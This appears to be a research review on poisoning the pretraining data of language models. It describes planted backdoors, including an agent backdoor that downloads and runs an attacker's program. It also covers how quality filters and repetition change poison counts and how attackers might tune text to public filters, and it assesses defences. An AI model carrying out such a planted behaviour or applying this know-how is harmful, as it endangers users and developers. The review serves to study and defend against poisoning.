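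After pretraining, Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept 4% and 14%. At the lower rates, the two largest kept between 14% and 21%, but the effect had been smaller to begin with. When the poison had no question-and-answer labels and so looked more like ordinary comments, almost none of the effect remained in the two largest models.

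### What later training removes

Most people use a model only after post-training, so a backdoor has to survive that stage to affect them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues put their models through two common forms of it. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. At a poison rate of 0.1%, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards:

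- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts.
- A second backdoor made models repeat the private text in their prompts.
- The attack without a trigger still slanted comparisons between products and between facts.

The fourth was a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests. It did not measurably increase unsafe answers, although the trigger often made the text incoherent.

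Souly and colleagues removed most of their language-switching backdoor with a small amount of training. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. These examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not think to use them.

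General training on clean text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly. When the team continued Pythia's pretraining without poison, the attack's success rate declined over thousands of steps, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Over the same period, the model mostly stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

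*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor weakened refusals, and the DPO data taught the model to prefer harmless answers. Together, these results suggest that post-training is best at removing behaviour it directly trains against. Safety training covers harmful requests but is unlikely to cover gibberish after a strange phrase. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted fit this pattern less well, because they faded during general safety and chat training.

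### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that poisoning can survive post-training. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb text, including 0.1% poison. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. This post-training followed the structure of Olmo 3's, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

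The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur in a user's own request. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if the agent issued the harmful command at least once.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
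|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training. When given the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command in 50.9% of single attempts. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued it, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The backdoor was mostly invisible right after pretraining and appeared once fine-tuning had taught the models to act as agents.

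However, a rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents. By Graf and colleagues' estimate for reader comments, an attacker would have to try commenting on almost 400 million random pages to get that many documents into a corpus. Hu and colleagues also trained models with less poison.

| Parameters | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts that set off the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
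| 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | File path | 15, 40 and 100 billion | 250 | 0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |

With 250 documents, the agents never issued the command. The two smaller models also scored 0% with 250 documents and the rare string. This is the clearest sign so far that 250 is not a general threshold. The results with 50,000 documents are too erratic to show whether the number needed stays constant, because each row comes from one training run per model, and runs that differed only in their random starting point often gave very different results.

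The two 250-document tests used different amounts of poisoned text. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680. In total tokens, 250 of the longer documents are closer to 2,500 of the shorter ones than to 250, and 2,500 of the shorter ones did leave a faint backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model. Anthropic argues that the 250-document finding is of limited use to attackers because their main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, and an attacker who was sure of one page could make it longer. None of these pretraining experiments tested whether one long document can replace several short ones.

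### Beyond 13 billion parameters

Nobody seems to have published a similar pretraining test on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

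Evidence from smaller models suggests that poisoning tends to get easier as model size increases. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues gave all three model sizes the same clean data and the same amount of poison, and the largest was the most vulnerable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. However, Graf and colleagues' results suggest that poison survives less well in larger models, which lost more of the planted preference during fine-tuning.

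The amount of clean text between poisoned documents may matter more than model size. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, 250 poisoned documents were about one billion tokens apart on average. Spread over the 23.8 trillion tokens used to train Reflection's Beam, they would be about 95 billion tokens apart. Clean training slowly erodes a backdoor, so if the documents are far enough apart, the effect of one might fade before the model trains on the next. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, which is too narrow a range to show whether this happens or at what distance.

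## What does heavy filtering do to the number and share of poisoned documents?

Heavy filtering can reduce the number of poisoned documents while raising their share of the dataset, because it also removes clean documents that would have diluted the remaining poison. The change in number depends on the fraction of poisoned documents that survive filtering, and the change in share also depends on the fraction of clean documents that survive.

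### Count and fraction after filtering

Suppose a crawl contains k poisoned documents and N clean ones. A filter keeps a share p of the poisoned documents and a share c of the clean ones, which leaves

poison count = kp

poison fraction = kp / (kp + Nc)

Neither survival rate can be more than 1, so filtering alone never raises the count. The effect on the fraction is easier to see from the number of poisoned documents per clean document, which starts at k/N and becomes

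kp / Nc = (k/N) × (p/c)

If a filter keeps a fraction p of the poisoned documents and a fraction c of the clean ones, it multiplies the ratio of poisoned to clean documents by p/c, the enrichment ratio. When poison is rare, the poisoned share of the dataset changes by almost exactly the same factor, so it rises only if p is greater than c.

Take 1,000 poisoned documents among 10 million clean ones, and a filter that keeps 10% of the clean text.

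| Survival rate of the poison | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents left | Poison fraction (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.010% |
| 2% (below the clean rate) | 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.002% |
| 10% (equal to it) | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.010% |
| 40% (above it) | 400 | 1,000,000 | 0.040% |

In the last row, the filter removes 600 of the 1,000 poisoned documents but quadruples their share of the corpus. A filter can multiply the share by at most 1/c, which happens when all the poisoned documents survive. The limit for this filter is tenfold. DCLM's full recipe keeps about one document in seventy, so if every poisoned document passed it, their share would be about seventy times what it was in the crawl.

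### Enrichment in tests of real filters

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the anti-AI tools' output passes the public recipes. They didn't calculate enrichment ratios, but dividing their survival rates gives rough estimates.

| Text | Filter | Ratio to all raw pages | Ratio to raw English pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | FineWeb | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Poison Fountain prose | C4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
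| Poison Fountain prose | DCLM's classifier alone | not reported | 3.8 |
| Nepenthes, generated from web text | FineWeb | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Nepenthes, generated from web text | C4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A blogger's homemade tarpit | FineWeb | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| A blogger's homemade tarpit | C4 | 4.2 | 1.4 |

The first column of ratios compares the poison's share of the finished corpus with its share of the crawl. By that measure, FineWeb's and C4's recipes both concentrate Poison Fountain's prose. But only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English, so removing the other languages can multiply the share of any English text by about 3.6. The second column removes that effect by comparing how often each recipe keeps the poison with how often it keeps ordinary English pages. FineWeb's recipe keeps Poison Fountain's prose less than half as often as those pages. C4's ratio of 1.1 is close enough to 1 to be due to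 chance in samples of this size.

For code, the ratio is 0.99, so StarCoder2's recipe leaves the poison fraction about where it was.

Only one Poison Fountain document and about four raw pages survived DCLM's full recipe, too few for a meaningful ratio. The classifier's ratio of 3.8 can't be used for the full recipe either, because the rules that run first may remove the documents that the classifier would have been more likely to keep.

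The homemade tarpit, whose pages are meaningless but well punctuated, has the highest ratios in the table, but these are based on only 55 distinct pages. Common Crawl had stored 179 copies of those pages, including one page under 13 different addresses, so removing near-duplicates cuts this tarpit's count by more than two thirds before any quality filtering. Removing near-duplicates would not reduce Poison Fountain's count, because its stored documents were all distinct.

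### Exam questions as a stand-in

A test in *Gaperon* comes closer to showing how much a classifier can enrich text in a style it favours. *Gaperon* hid 35 exam questions among 99,965 FineWeb documents. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K, and ten from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions made up 0.025% of the collection, and DCLM's classifier ranked all of them in the top 5%. A filter that kept only the top 5% would leave 5,000 documents, including all 25 questions, and raise their share to 0.5%. This twentyfold increase is the largest that a filter that keeps 5% of documents can produce.

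FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank the questions high. Gaperon's own classifier did not raise their rank much, although it also learned from a language model's ratings. Gaperon's ratings covered accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, whereas DCLM's good examples are largely questions with direct answers. The enrichment seems to depend more on the examples a classifier learns from than on how strict the filter is.

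Real corpora show some evidence of the same effect. The team searched the training data of the first OLMo model and of OLMo 2 for the exact wording of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the first corpus and 24% in the second, which consists mostly of text that DCLM's classifier selected. The corpora differ in other ways, and some matches are false alarms, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could appear anywhere. Still, the increase is consistent with the results of the hidden-question test.

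An attacker who can write in the style of the exam questions might get similar enrichment if the poison still works in that form and the page passes the other steps.

### Backdoors depend mostly on the count

In the fixed-count experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not, across a range of model sizes and poison fractions. If that holds, an enrichment ratio is a poor guide to the danger of a backdoor. In the worked example, a filter that keeps 10% of the poison leaves 100 documents, too few for that backdoor, although the poisoned fraction hasn't changed. A filter that keeps 40% leaves 400, which would be enough, but those 400 would probably have been enough even if the filter had not cut the clean text tenfold.

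The fraction of poisoned documents could still have a small effect. Filtering brings the surviving poisoned documents closer together in training, by a factor equal to the enrichment ratio. Training on clean documents slowly weakens a backdoor, so shorter gaps between poisoned ones might help it last when the corpus is very large.

*Gaperon* includes a backdoor experiment on corpora of trillions of tokens. The team planted 25,600 poisoned samples for each of two triggers, one that switches a model from English to French and one that switches it to German. The experiment doesn't settle how heavy filtering changes the number or share of poisoned documents.

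| Parameters | Success of the French trigger | Success of the German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The largest model is nearly twice the size of any in the fixed-count experiments, and the backdoor worked almost every time. However, the model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so samples with the same trigger were only about 80 million tokens apart on average, compared with about one billion in the 13-billion-parameter runs with 250 documents. The team also tried only one number of samples, so the result doesn't show how few would have been enough.

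### General damage depends on the fraction

An attacker might instead want to make a model worse at everything. Halder and colleagues studied this kind of harm by training pairs of OLMo-style models that differed only in whether some of the data was poisoned. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

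If Δ is 0.1, the poisoned model's perplexity is 10% higher. Over the range they tested, the damage roughly followed a power law in the poison fraction of tokens, ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

*C* sets the overall size of the damage, and *a* determines how quickly the damage grows with the fraction. Both changed during training and were larger for larger models at a comparable point.

The exponent was not a whole number, which surprised the researchers. They prove that in a smooth mathematical model, a small amount of poison, ε, shifts the trained weights by an amount proportional to ε. Error is lowest at the best weights, so a small shift away from them raises it only in proportion to the square of the shift. The damage should therefore grow as ε², and an exponent that isn't a whole number means that some assumption of the smooth model fails.

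They attribute this to rare examples, which carry a lot of the information in language data. They work this out exactly in a much simpler model, where the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each feature the model has to learn. With plenty of clean data, every feature gets a little poison and enough clean data to outweigh it. When clean data is scarce, most features get no poison, but a single poisoned example can overwhelm the few clean ones for the feature it affects.

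With one typical setting for how common extreme examples are, the exponent a is 1 when clean data is plentiful and 0.5 when it is scarce. The difference is large when poison is rare. If the poisoned fraction is one in 10,000, ε is 0.0001 but ε^0.5 is 0.01. Heavy filtering might therefore do harm even if the enrichment ratio is 1, because it leaves less clean data for each feature. But this extrapolates from a simple regression model, and Halder and colleagues describe the link to real language models as an open question.

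Under the power law, a filter that multiplies the poisoned fraction by E would multiply general damage by E^a. For C4's enrichment ratio of 3.3, the damage would rise 1.8-fold if a is 0.5, 3.3-fold if a is 1, and about elevenfold if a is 2.

Few outsiders could cause noticeable damage in this way. Halder and colleagues used larger poison fractions than researchers use in backdoor experiments because they wanted a measurable effect on overall quality. They warn that the law may not hold for very small fractions. DCLM-Baseline has roughly 3 billion documents, so poisoning 0.1% of them would take about 3 million documents that survive filtering. FineWeb's recipe keeps 13.0% of Poison Fountain prose, and at that rate an attacker would have to get about 23 million documents into the crawl.

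Much of the text the tarpits produce may do no lasting harm, even in large amounts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested two kinds of junk text, random letter strings and real web pages with their words shuffled. The researchers added up to eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. The junk made small models worse, but the harm shrank as models grew. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better on most of the mixtures with shuffled text than on ordinary text alone, probably because shuffled pages still show which words occur together.

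Shuffled pages are more like Markov text than like Poison Fountain's fluent errors. The paper predicts that a model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the wrong capital. It also reports a search for such errors in Common Crawl, in which a language model compared pages with MMLU questions and answers in four subjects. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one. Training data may therefore contain plenty of true text to counter a false claim about a well-covered topic, but very little to counter one about an obscure topic.

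### Repeating the best-scoring text

Filtering can leave too little text for a long training run, and developers then show the model the same documents more than once. The number of times a model trains on poison, its exposures, can therefore rise even though the count can't. If r is the repeat rate of the surviving poison, then

exposures = k × p × r

This is more than k whenever p × r is greater than 1. With a repeat rate of seven, that happens if more than one in seven poisoned documents survive.

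The number of times a model trains on the same text varies widely between recipes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection trained on 5.5 trillion distinct tokens of English web text an average of 1.51 times each, for a total of 8.3 trillion. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models that trained four times on the same 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. In *K2-V2* (2025), the number depends on how many copies of a page the crawl contained, from three for a page with two to five copies to ten for a page with more than 1,000.

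Suppose 100 poisoned documents survive filtering.

| Recipe | Repeat rate | Exposures from 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, average English web page | 1.51 | 151 |
| Beam, top quality tiers | about 2 | about 200 |
| *Loop the Loopies!* | 4 | 400 |
| Olmo 3, top 5% of a topic in its developers' example | 7 | 700 |
| *K2-V2*, pages with more than 1,000 copies | 10 | 1,000 |

Beam and Olmo 3 both repeat the highest-scoring text most, so poison that a classifier scores highly survives filtering and then appears more often in training. Reflection kept nine of the 20 tiers, and Beam trained on them about 1.5 times on average, so across all 20 tiers a page appears about 0.68 times (0.45 × 1.5). A page in the top tier appears about twice, which is three times the average. These tiers come after Reflection's earlier filters, so the threefold gain adds to any enrichment from those filters.

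Beam's repeat rates are higher for code (2.32) and for science and mathematics (2.11) than for web pages. Repetition could increase poisoned code the most, since StarCoder2's recipe removes hardly any of Poison Fountain's code. But Reflection used its own code filters, and nobody has tested Poison Fountain against them.

The *K2-V2* recipe merges the copies of a page into one document, then repeats that document based on how many copies the crawl contained. The model trains three times on a page that had two copies, so the page gets more exposures than it had copies. A page that had 1,000 copies gets eight exposures.

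Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, point out that DCLM-Baseline still contains many duplicates, because its makers split the corpus into parts and removed duplicates only within each part. A page with many copies could therefore appear several times without anyone deciding to repeat it. Their method for choosing how often to repeat each document would give some protection. It ranks each document by classifier score and by number of copies, then uses the worse rank, so a poisoned page that scores well but exists in only one copy would rank low.

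### Do repeats count as separate documents?

If repeats work as well as distinct documents, 250 exposures could come from training on 63 documents four times each, or on 36 documents seven times each. Training repeatedly on 100 poisoned documents could then be dangerous, even though 100 were too few in the fixed-count experiments.

Those experiments varied the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text, but not how often a model trained on each document. In *Gaperon*, the models trained on each poisoned sample once. Neither set of results shows how repeating a poisoned document in training changes its effect.

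Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a backdoor requires a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned documents, which suggests that repeats of the same document should count toward that number. When a model trains on a corpus four times, the repeats of a document are usually far apart, so each one provides a separate step. They might also renew a backdoor that clean training has started to erode.

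However, a model may learn less from seeing one poisoned document ten times than from seeing ten different ones once each. It can memorise a repeated document without learning to respond to the trigger elsewhere. When the trigger is the only thing that many different texts have in common, the model can learn to respond to it in any context.

Results for ordinary text suggest that the first few repeats help nearly as much as new documents. Fang and colleagues trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, using either all new text or a smaller amount repeated up to ten times. They measured the average score on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance.

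| Times through the data | Score with the usual weight decay | Best score after adjusting weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Weight decay continually pulls a model's weights towards zero, which discourages memorisation. With a suitable setting, training on the same documents five times does little harm to average test results. Repetition may affect a backdoor differently, because a backdoor is one narrow association, while a test average reflects broad knowledge. Researchers could check this by training two otherwise identical models, one on 250 distinct poisoned documents and the other on 50 poisoned documents repeated five times.

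### Small repeated corpora against larger ones

How often this matters depends on whether developers prefer a small, repeated corpus to a large one with looser filtering. Fang and colleagues compared DCLM-Baseline with the corpus it was selected from, which was about ten times larger and had been filtered by the rules but not by the classifier. Ten passes through the smaller set produced better models than one pass through the larger, as long as they raised the weight decay. The advantage can disappear if the smaller set has too little distinct text for the size of the model.

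*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found a similar result for German, which has much less web text to choose from. Models trained repeatedly on a small, information-rich selection did better than models trained on a random sample without repetition. They stayed ahead well beyond four passes, the point at which earlier research found that repetition starts to lose value.

Very narrow selections run out of text sooner. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compared different bands of quality scores and found that models trained on the top 1% overfitted, meaning that they began to memorise the text. With the smallest pool of data, a band from the 95th to the 99th percentile was best at first, but a wider band starting at the 90th overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. With five times as much data, the wider band overtook it after about 14 billion tokens,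 and with ten times as much, it had not done so by 30 billion.

Reflection's tests showed the same trend. The best selection widened from the top three of 20 tiers for its smallest test models to the top six for its largest. Training more often on the better tiers made the final mix about 10% more efficient than sampling them all equally.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that, with enough computation, models do best with no filtering at all. Its main experiment used a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the whole sample than on any of five filtered versions, including one from DCLM's recipe that kept only 2.1% of the tokens. Extrapolating to DCLM's full 240-trillion-token pool, the paper estimates that unfiltered text would overtake rule-filtered text at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times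 its estimate for the largest training runs so far.

Dropping the filter would be a bad choice for limiting backdoors. It brings back clean text, which may lower the poison fraction, but it also raises p, the share of poisoned documents kept, to 1. If a model trained on the unfiltered crawl for four passes, k poisoned documents would produce 4k exposures. With the same number of passes and a filter that kept 13% of the poisoned documents, there would be about 0.5k. The paper's experiment could not have shown this difference because its random junk contained no triggers.

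### How many documents an attacker needs

Filtering protects against backdoors mainly by making an attacker supply more documents. If each poisoned document survives filtering with probability p, an average of 250/p must enter the filters for 250 to survive.

| Text and recipe | Survival rate | Documents needed before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 250 |
| Poison Fountain code, StarCoder2 | 93.6% | 267 |
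| Poison Fountain prose, C4 | 50.8% | 492 |
| Poison Fountain prose, FineWeb | 13.0% | 1,923 |
| Poison Fountain prose, DCLM | 0.1% | about 250,000 |

The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single surviving document. Allowing for chance, the true number could be anywhere from about 43,000 to almost 10 million. Poison Fountain's text is only a stand-in for backdoor documents, since nobody has shown that it plants a backdoor. Documents built around a trigger may pass filtering at different rates.

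The same survival rates limit how much an attacker could gain by tuning text to a public filter. Tuning can raise the survival rate p to at most 1, so it can multiply the number of surviving poisoned documents by at most 1/p. This limit is 1.07 for StarCoder2's recipe, which already lets nearly everything through, 7.7 for FineWeb's, and roughly 1,000 for DCLM's. DCLM's recipe therefore gives the most protection against untuned text, but it could also lose the most protection if attackers learn to write for it.

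## Which defences still work when the recipe is public?

Attackers can tune their text to a published filter, so the filter's results on untuned text poorly predict how well it will work against them. Other defences lose little or nothing when attackers know how they work, and security engineers prefer these, following Kerckhoffs's principle. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe the principle as not relying too much on obscurity and assuming that the adversary knows the system.

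| Defence | Does publication weaken it? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judging pages by their source | Little | Proposed, with one indirect check |
| Removing readers' comments | No | Proposed |
| Comparing snapshots of a page | Little | Proposed |
| Checking facts and code | No | Weak results from simple checks |
| Rewriting documents | Partly | Tested on web pages, without training a model |
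| Private classifier or secret cut-off | Yes | Indirect, from spam filters |
| Random selection | Partly | Tested on spam and malware |
| Retraining the filter for each crawl | Only if the new filter comes out before the crawl | Tested on spam |
| Scanning the trained model | Partly | Tested on models with planted backdoors |
| Further clean training | No | Tested, with slow effects |
| Restricting an agent's actions | Little | Proposed for poisoned agents |

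A defence against backdoors has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If a detector catches a share R of n poisoned documents, n × (1 − R) get through. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. To leave only 100, a detector would have to catch 90% of 1,000 poisoned documents, or 99% of 10,000. False alarms matter much less. If a detector wrongly removed 1% of DCLM-Baseline's roughly 3 billion documents, the dataset would lose 30 million, far fewer than the quality filter already discards.

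Attackers also have the disadvantage of moving first, even when the recipe is public. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders can inspect both the data and the trained model after attackers have chosen their documents.

### Where the text came from

Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance, the record of where a text came from, to flag pages on which anyone can post without an account, or to give those pages less weight. Attackers can't get around this by rewording their text. Little data should be lost, because only about 0.8% of crawled pages had a comment form that anyone could use (23% of the 3.4% with comments).

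Site owners could also make posting harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or flagging repetitive comments. A change to WordPress alone could have a large effect, since 85% of the pages with comments run on it. But model developers can't make that change, and Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

Developers could also block known sources of poison. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for public posts that disclose them, because such posts led the team to all three of the anti-AI sites it traced in Common Crawl. But a blocklist made from those posts would have missed two sites run by the developer of the tarpit Iocaine. Those sites supplied 4,353 distinct documents, or 88.5% of the tool output the team found in the archive. Ordinary websites can also forward crawlers to Poison Fountain, so its text may appear under an address with a good reputation.

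A stricter policy would accept only trusted sources, but they supply too little text. Even Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern corpus, and anyone can edit it.

### Comments and snapshots

Graf and colleagues propose that a recipe could either delete comments before extracting a page's text or filter them separately from the rest of the page, for example by quality or age.

Deleting comments would keep out any poisoned comment that the software recognised as a comment, however well it was written. It would also remove useful discussion. DCLM's own examples of good text include Reddit posts, which are also submitted by users.

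Scoring comments separately would keep some of that discussion, but it could make a public classifier more useful to attackers. A short comment now hardly affects the score of a long page, so an attacker gains little by tuning its wording. If the classifier scored the comment alone, its wording would determine whether it passed.

A third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag any user-submitted text added between them. Common Crawl's dated snapshots make this possible for pages it has visited more than once. The comparison would have to come before near-duplicate removal, which may delete the earlier copy.

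Nobody seems to have measured how well this check works. It would flag comments from honest readers, which are also added after a page goes online. It would miss a poisoned comment posted before the first crawl, as well as poison written by the owner of a new site.

### Checking facts and code

Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying factual claims, the outside packages that code imports, and what programs do when they run. Knowing about these checks doesn't help an attacker who wants to spread errors, because the text would have to be correct to pass. The checks protect less against backdoors, since a poisoned document can be entirely true.

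The simplest code checks have not worked. Poison Fountain's code refers to missing packages less often than real code does. Among Python files that use the standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's refer to something that isn't in it, compared with 3.8% of real files. Most of the defects are of other kinds. The team's readers found misuse of a real programming interface in 57.9% of the code documents and broken logic in 56.7%. Checking imports catches neither. Running the code could expose more of these errors, but many files can't run without the rest of their project.

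The six language models that the team tried were poor at finding defects in prose. Stronger models might do better, but using one to read every document would be expensive. Developers could save money by checking only the documents that pass every other filter.

Another option is to check the trained model's answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a method that flags implausible answers by comparing them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical facts and the connections between them. This avoids checking the whole corpus, but it works only in fields that have a reliable reference.

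### Rewriting documents

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They inserted four kinds of poison into web pages that had passed all the quality filters, split each page into passages of at most 225 words, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia. Then they rejoined the passages and looked for the poison.

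| Poison | What they looked for | Documents | Still present | Present in question-and-answer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled characters | 257 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A question repeated after a trigger | The repeated phrase | 310 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger (jailbreak) | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| The same jailbreak | The harmful answer | 300 | 70.0% | not reported |
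| An opinion favouring one company or product over another | The opinion | 300 | 65.3% | 34.3% |

They used text matching to find the repeated phrases and jailbreak triggers, and GPT-4.1 to judge the rest. Other triggers survived at similar or lower rates.

A paraphrase should keep the meaning and change the wording. It can therefore drop random characters and a nonsense trigger, which have no meaning, and repeated copies of a question, which are redundant. A good paraphrase preserves an opinion because it is part of the meaning. The harmful answers survived for the same reason, but in most documents the trigger was gone. A model could still learn harmful content from them, but it would rarely see that content paired with the trigger.

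At these rates, an attacker would need to get about 21,000 gibberish documents past the quality filters for 250 to survive rewriting, but only 383 opinion documents. The team did not train models on the rewritten pages, so the effect of the surviving poison is unknown.

Rewriting may also work less well against triggers that have meaning. Hu and colleagues poisoned their command-running agents with either mock conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger or ordinary technical documents that presented the connection between trigger and command as a fact. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command on 3.2% of prompts after training on the conversations and 92.7% after training on the documents. A paraphrasing model would plausibly preserve a stated fact, though nobody seems to have tested this.

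### Corpora that are partly synthetic

Rewriting protects a corpus only if the paraphrases replace the originals. If 250 gibberish documents passed the filters, replacing every page with a paraphrase would leave about three of them, but adding the paraphrases to the originals would leave about 253. With 250 planted opinions, replacement would leave about 163, and adding paraphrases would raise the total to about 413. The model would then train on many of the opinions in two wordings, which might teach them better than exact repetition.

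The order of the steps matters too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style tends to raise their quality scores. A recipe that rewrites pages before scoring them could therefore help planted opinions pass the filter.

Models write other synthetic text in response to prompts, without starting from a web page. This text can carry poison if the model that writes it is itself poisoned. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found poisoned content in less than 0.1% of the text that poisoned models generated. Few prompts touched on the poisoned subject (between 0.00% and 0.24% in four large prompt collections), and the attacker had no control over which prompts the developers used. However, the paper also proposes an attack designed to spread through synthetic data.

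A rewriting model might also fail to recognise malicious text. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes giving it similar examples from a collection known to be safe, so that it doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. Developers would need a trusted collection that covers the same subjects as their data.

Even thorough paraphrasing can leave a hidden preference intact. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to favour one of four targets, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while answering general questions briefly. They then removed every answer that mentioned or visibly favoured the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

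None of the 11 defences the team tried stopped the attack consistently. When another model paraphrased every answer, the share of GPT-4.1's answers that named Reagan as a favourite fell only from 80% to 60%. The share fell from 50% to 44% for the United Kingdom and from 33% to 8% for Stalin. A language model given a full description of the attack flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Simple word counts did catch every example of an older attack that used an unusual trigger word.

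This attack is more of a danger to developers who use another party's synthetic data than to those who filter the web. In the main tests, all the training examples were poisoned. In others, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the effect depended on the fraction poisoned, not the count. An outsider could hardly poison such a large share of a pretraining corpus.

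### Private classifiers and secret cut-offs

A developer could publish most of a recipe but add a second classifier that outsiders cannot use. Attackers could still tune their text to the public classifier, but they would have to guess how the private one would score it. The second classifier would need different training examples, because one trained on the same examples would probably give similar scores. Classifiers trained on different examples can disagree, as when FineWeb-Edu's rejected most of the OLMo 2 web text that DCLM's had passed.

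Sethi and colleagues describe another advantage of keeping some informative features of a text out of the filter. If a filter uses all of them, attackers learn to imitate them all, and their text becomes hard to distinguish from genuine text. Attackers won't know to imitate the withheld features, so a mismatch between those and the imitated ones may reveal their text. A developer could look for groups of pages that score unusually high on the public classifier but low on the private one.

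Releasing the data may undo this secrecy. If a developer publishes both the original pool and the finished corpus, as with DCLM, anyone can see which documents the recipe kept and train an imitation of the withheld classifier. The imitation would be imperfect, but the attacker would have billions of examples to train it on.

Keeping the cut-off secret gives less protection, because attackers can aim for scores well above any likely cut-off. Releasing the corpus with its scores also reveals the cut-off.

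### Random selection and retraining

Several researchers have tried making filters unpredictable. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) suggests randomly reversing some decisions on items scoring near the cut-off. This should reduce a malware detector's accuracy only slightly, since most of its scores are far from it. Web pages' scores are probably more evenly spread, so a curation filter would reverse more decisions, but this may do little harm if pages with nearly equal scores are about equally useful.

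Other methods change the filter itself. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) reports a test on spam in which two classifiers used different, randomly chosen features. Under attack, the pair was 86.8% accurate, compared with 66.1% for a fixed filter. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) also reports that randomising spam and malware filters improved the balance between detection and false alarms, even against attacks the filters were not designed for.

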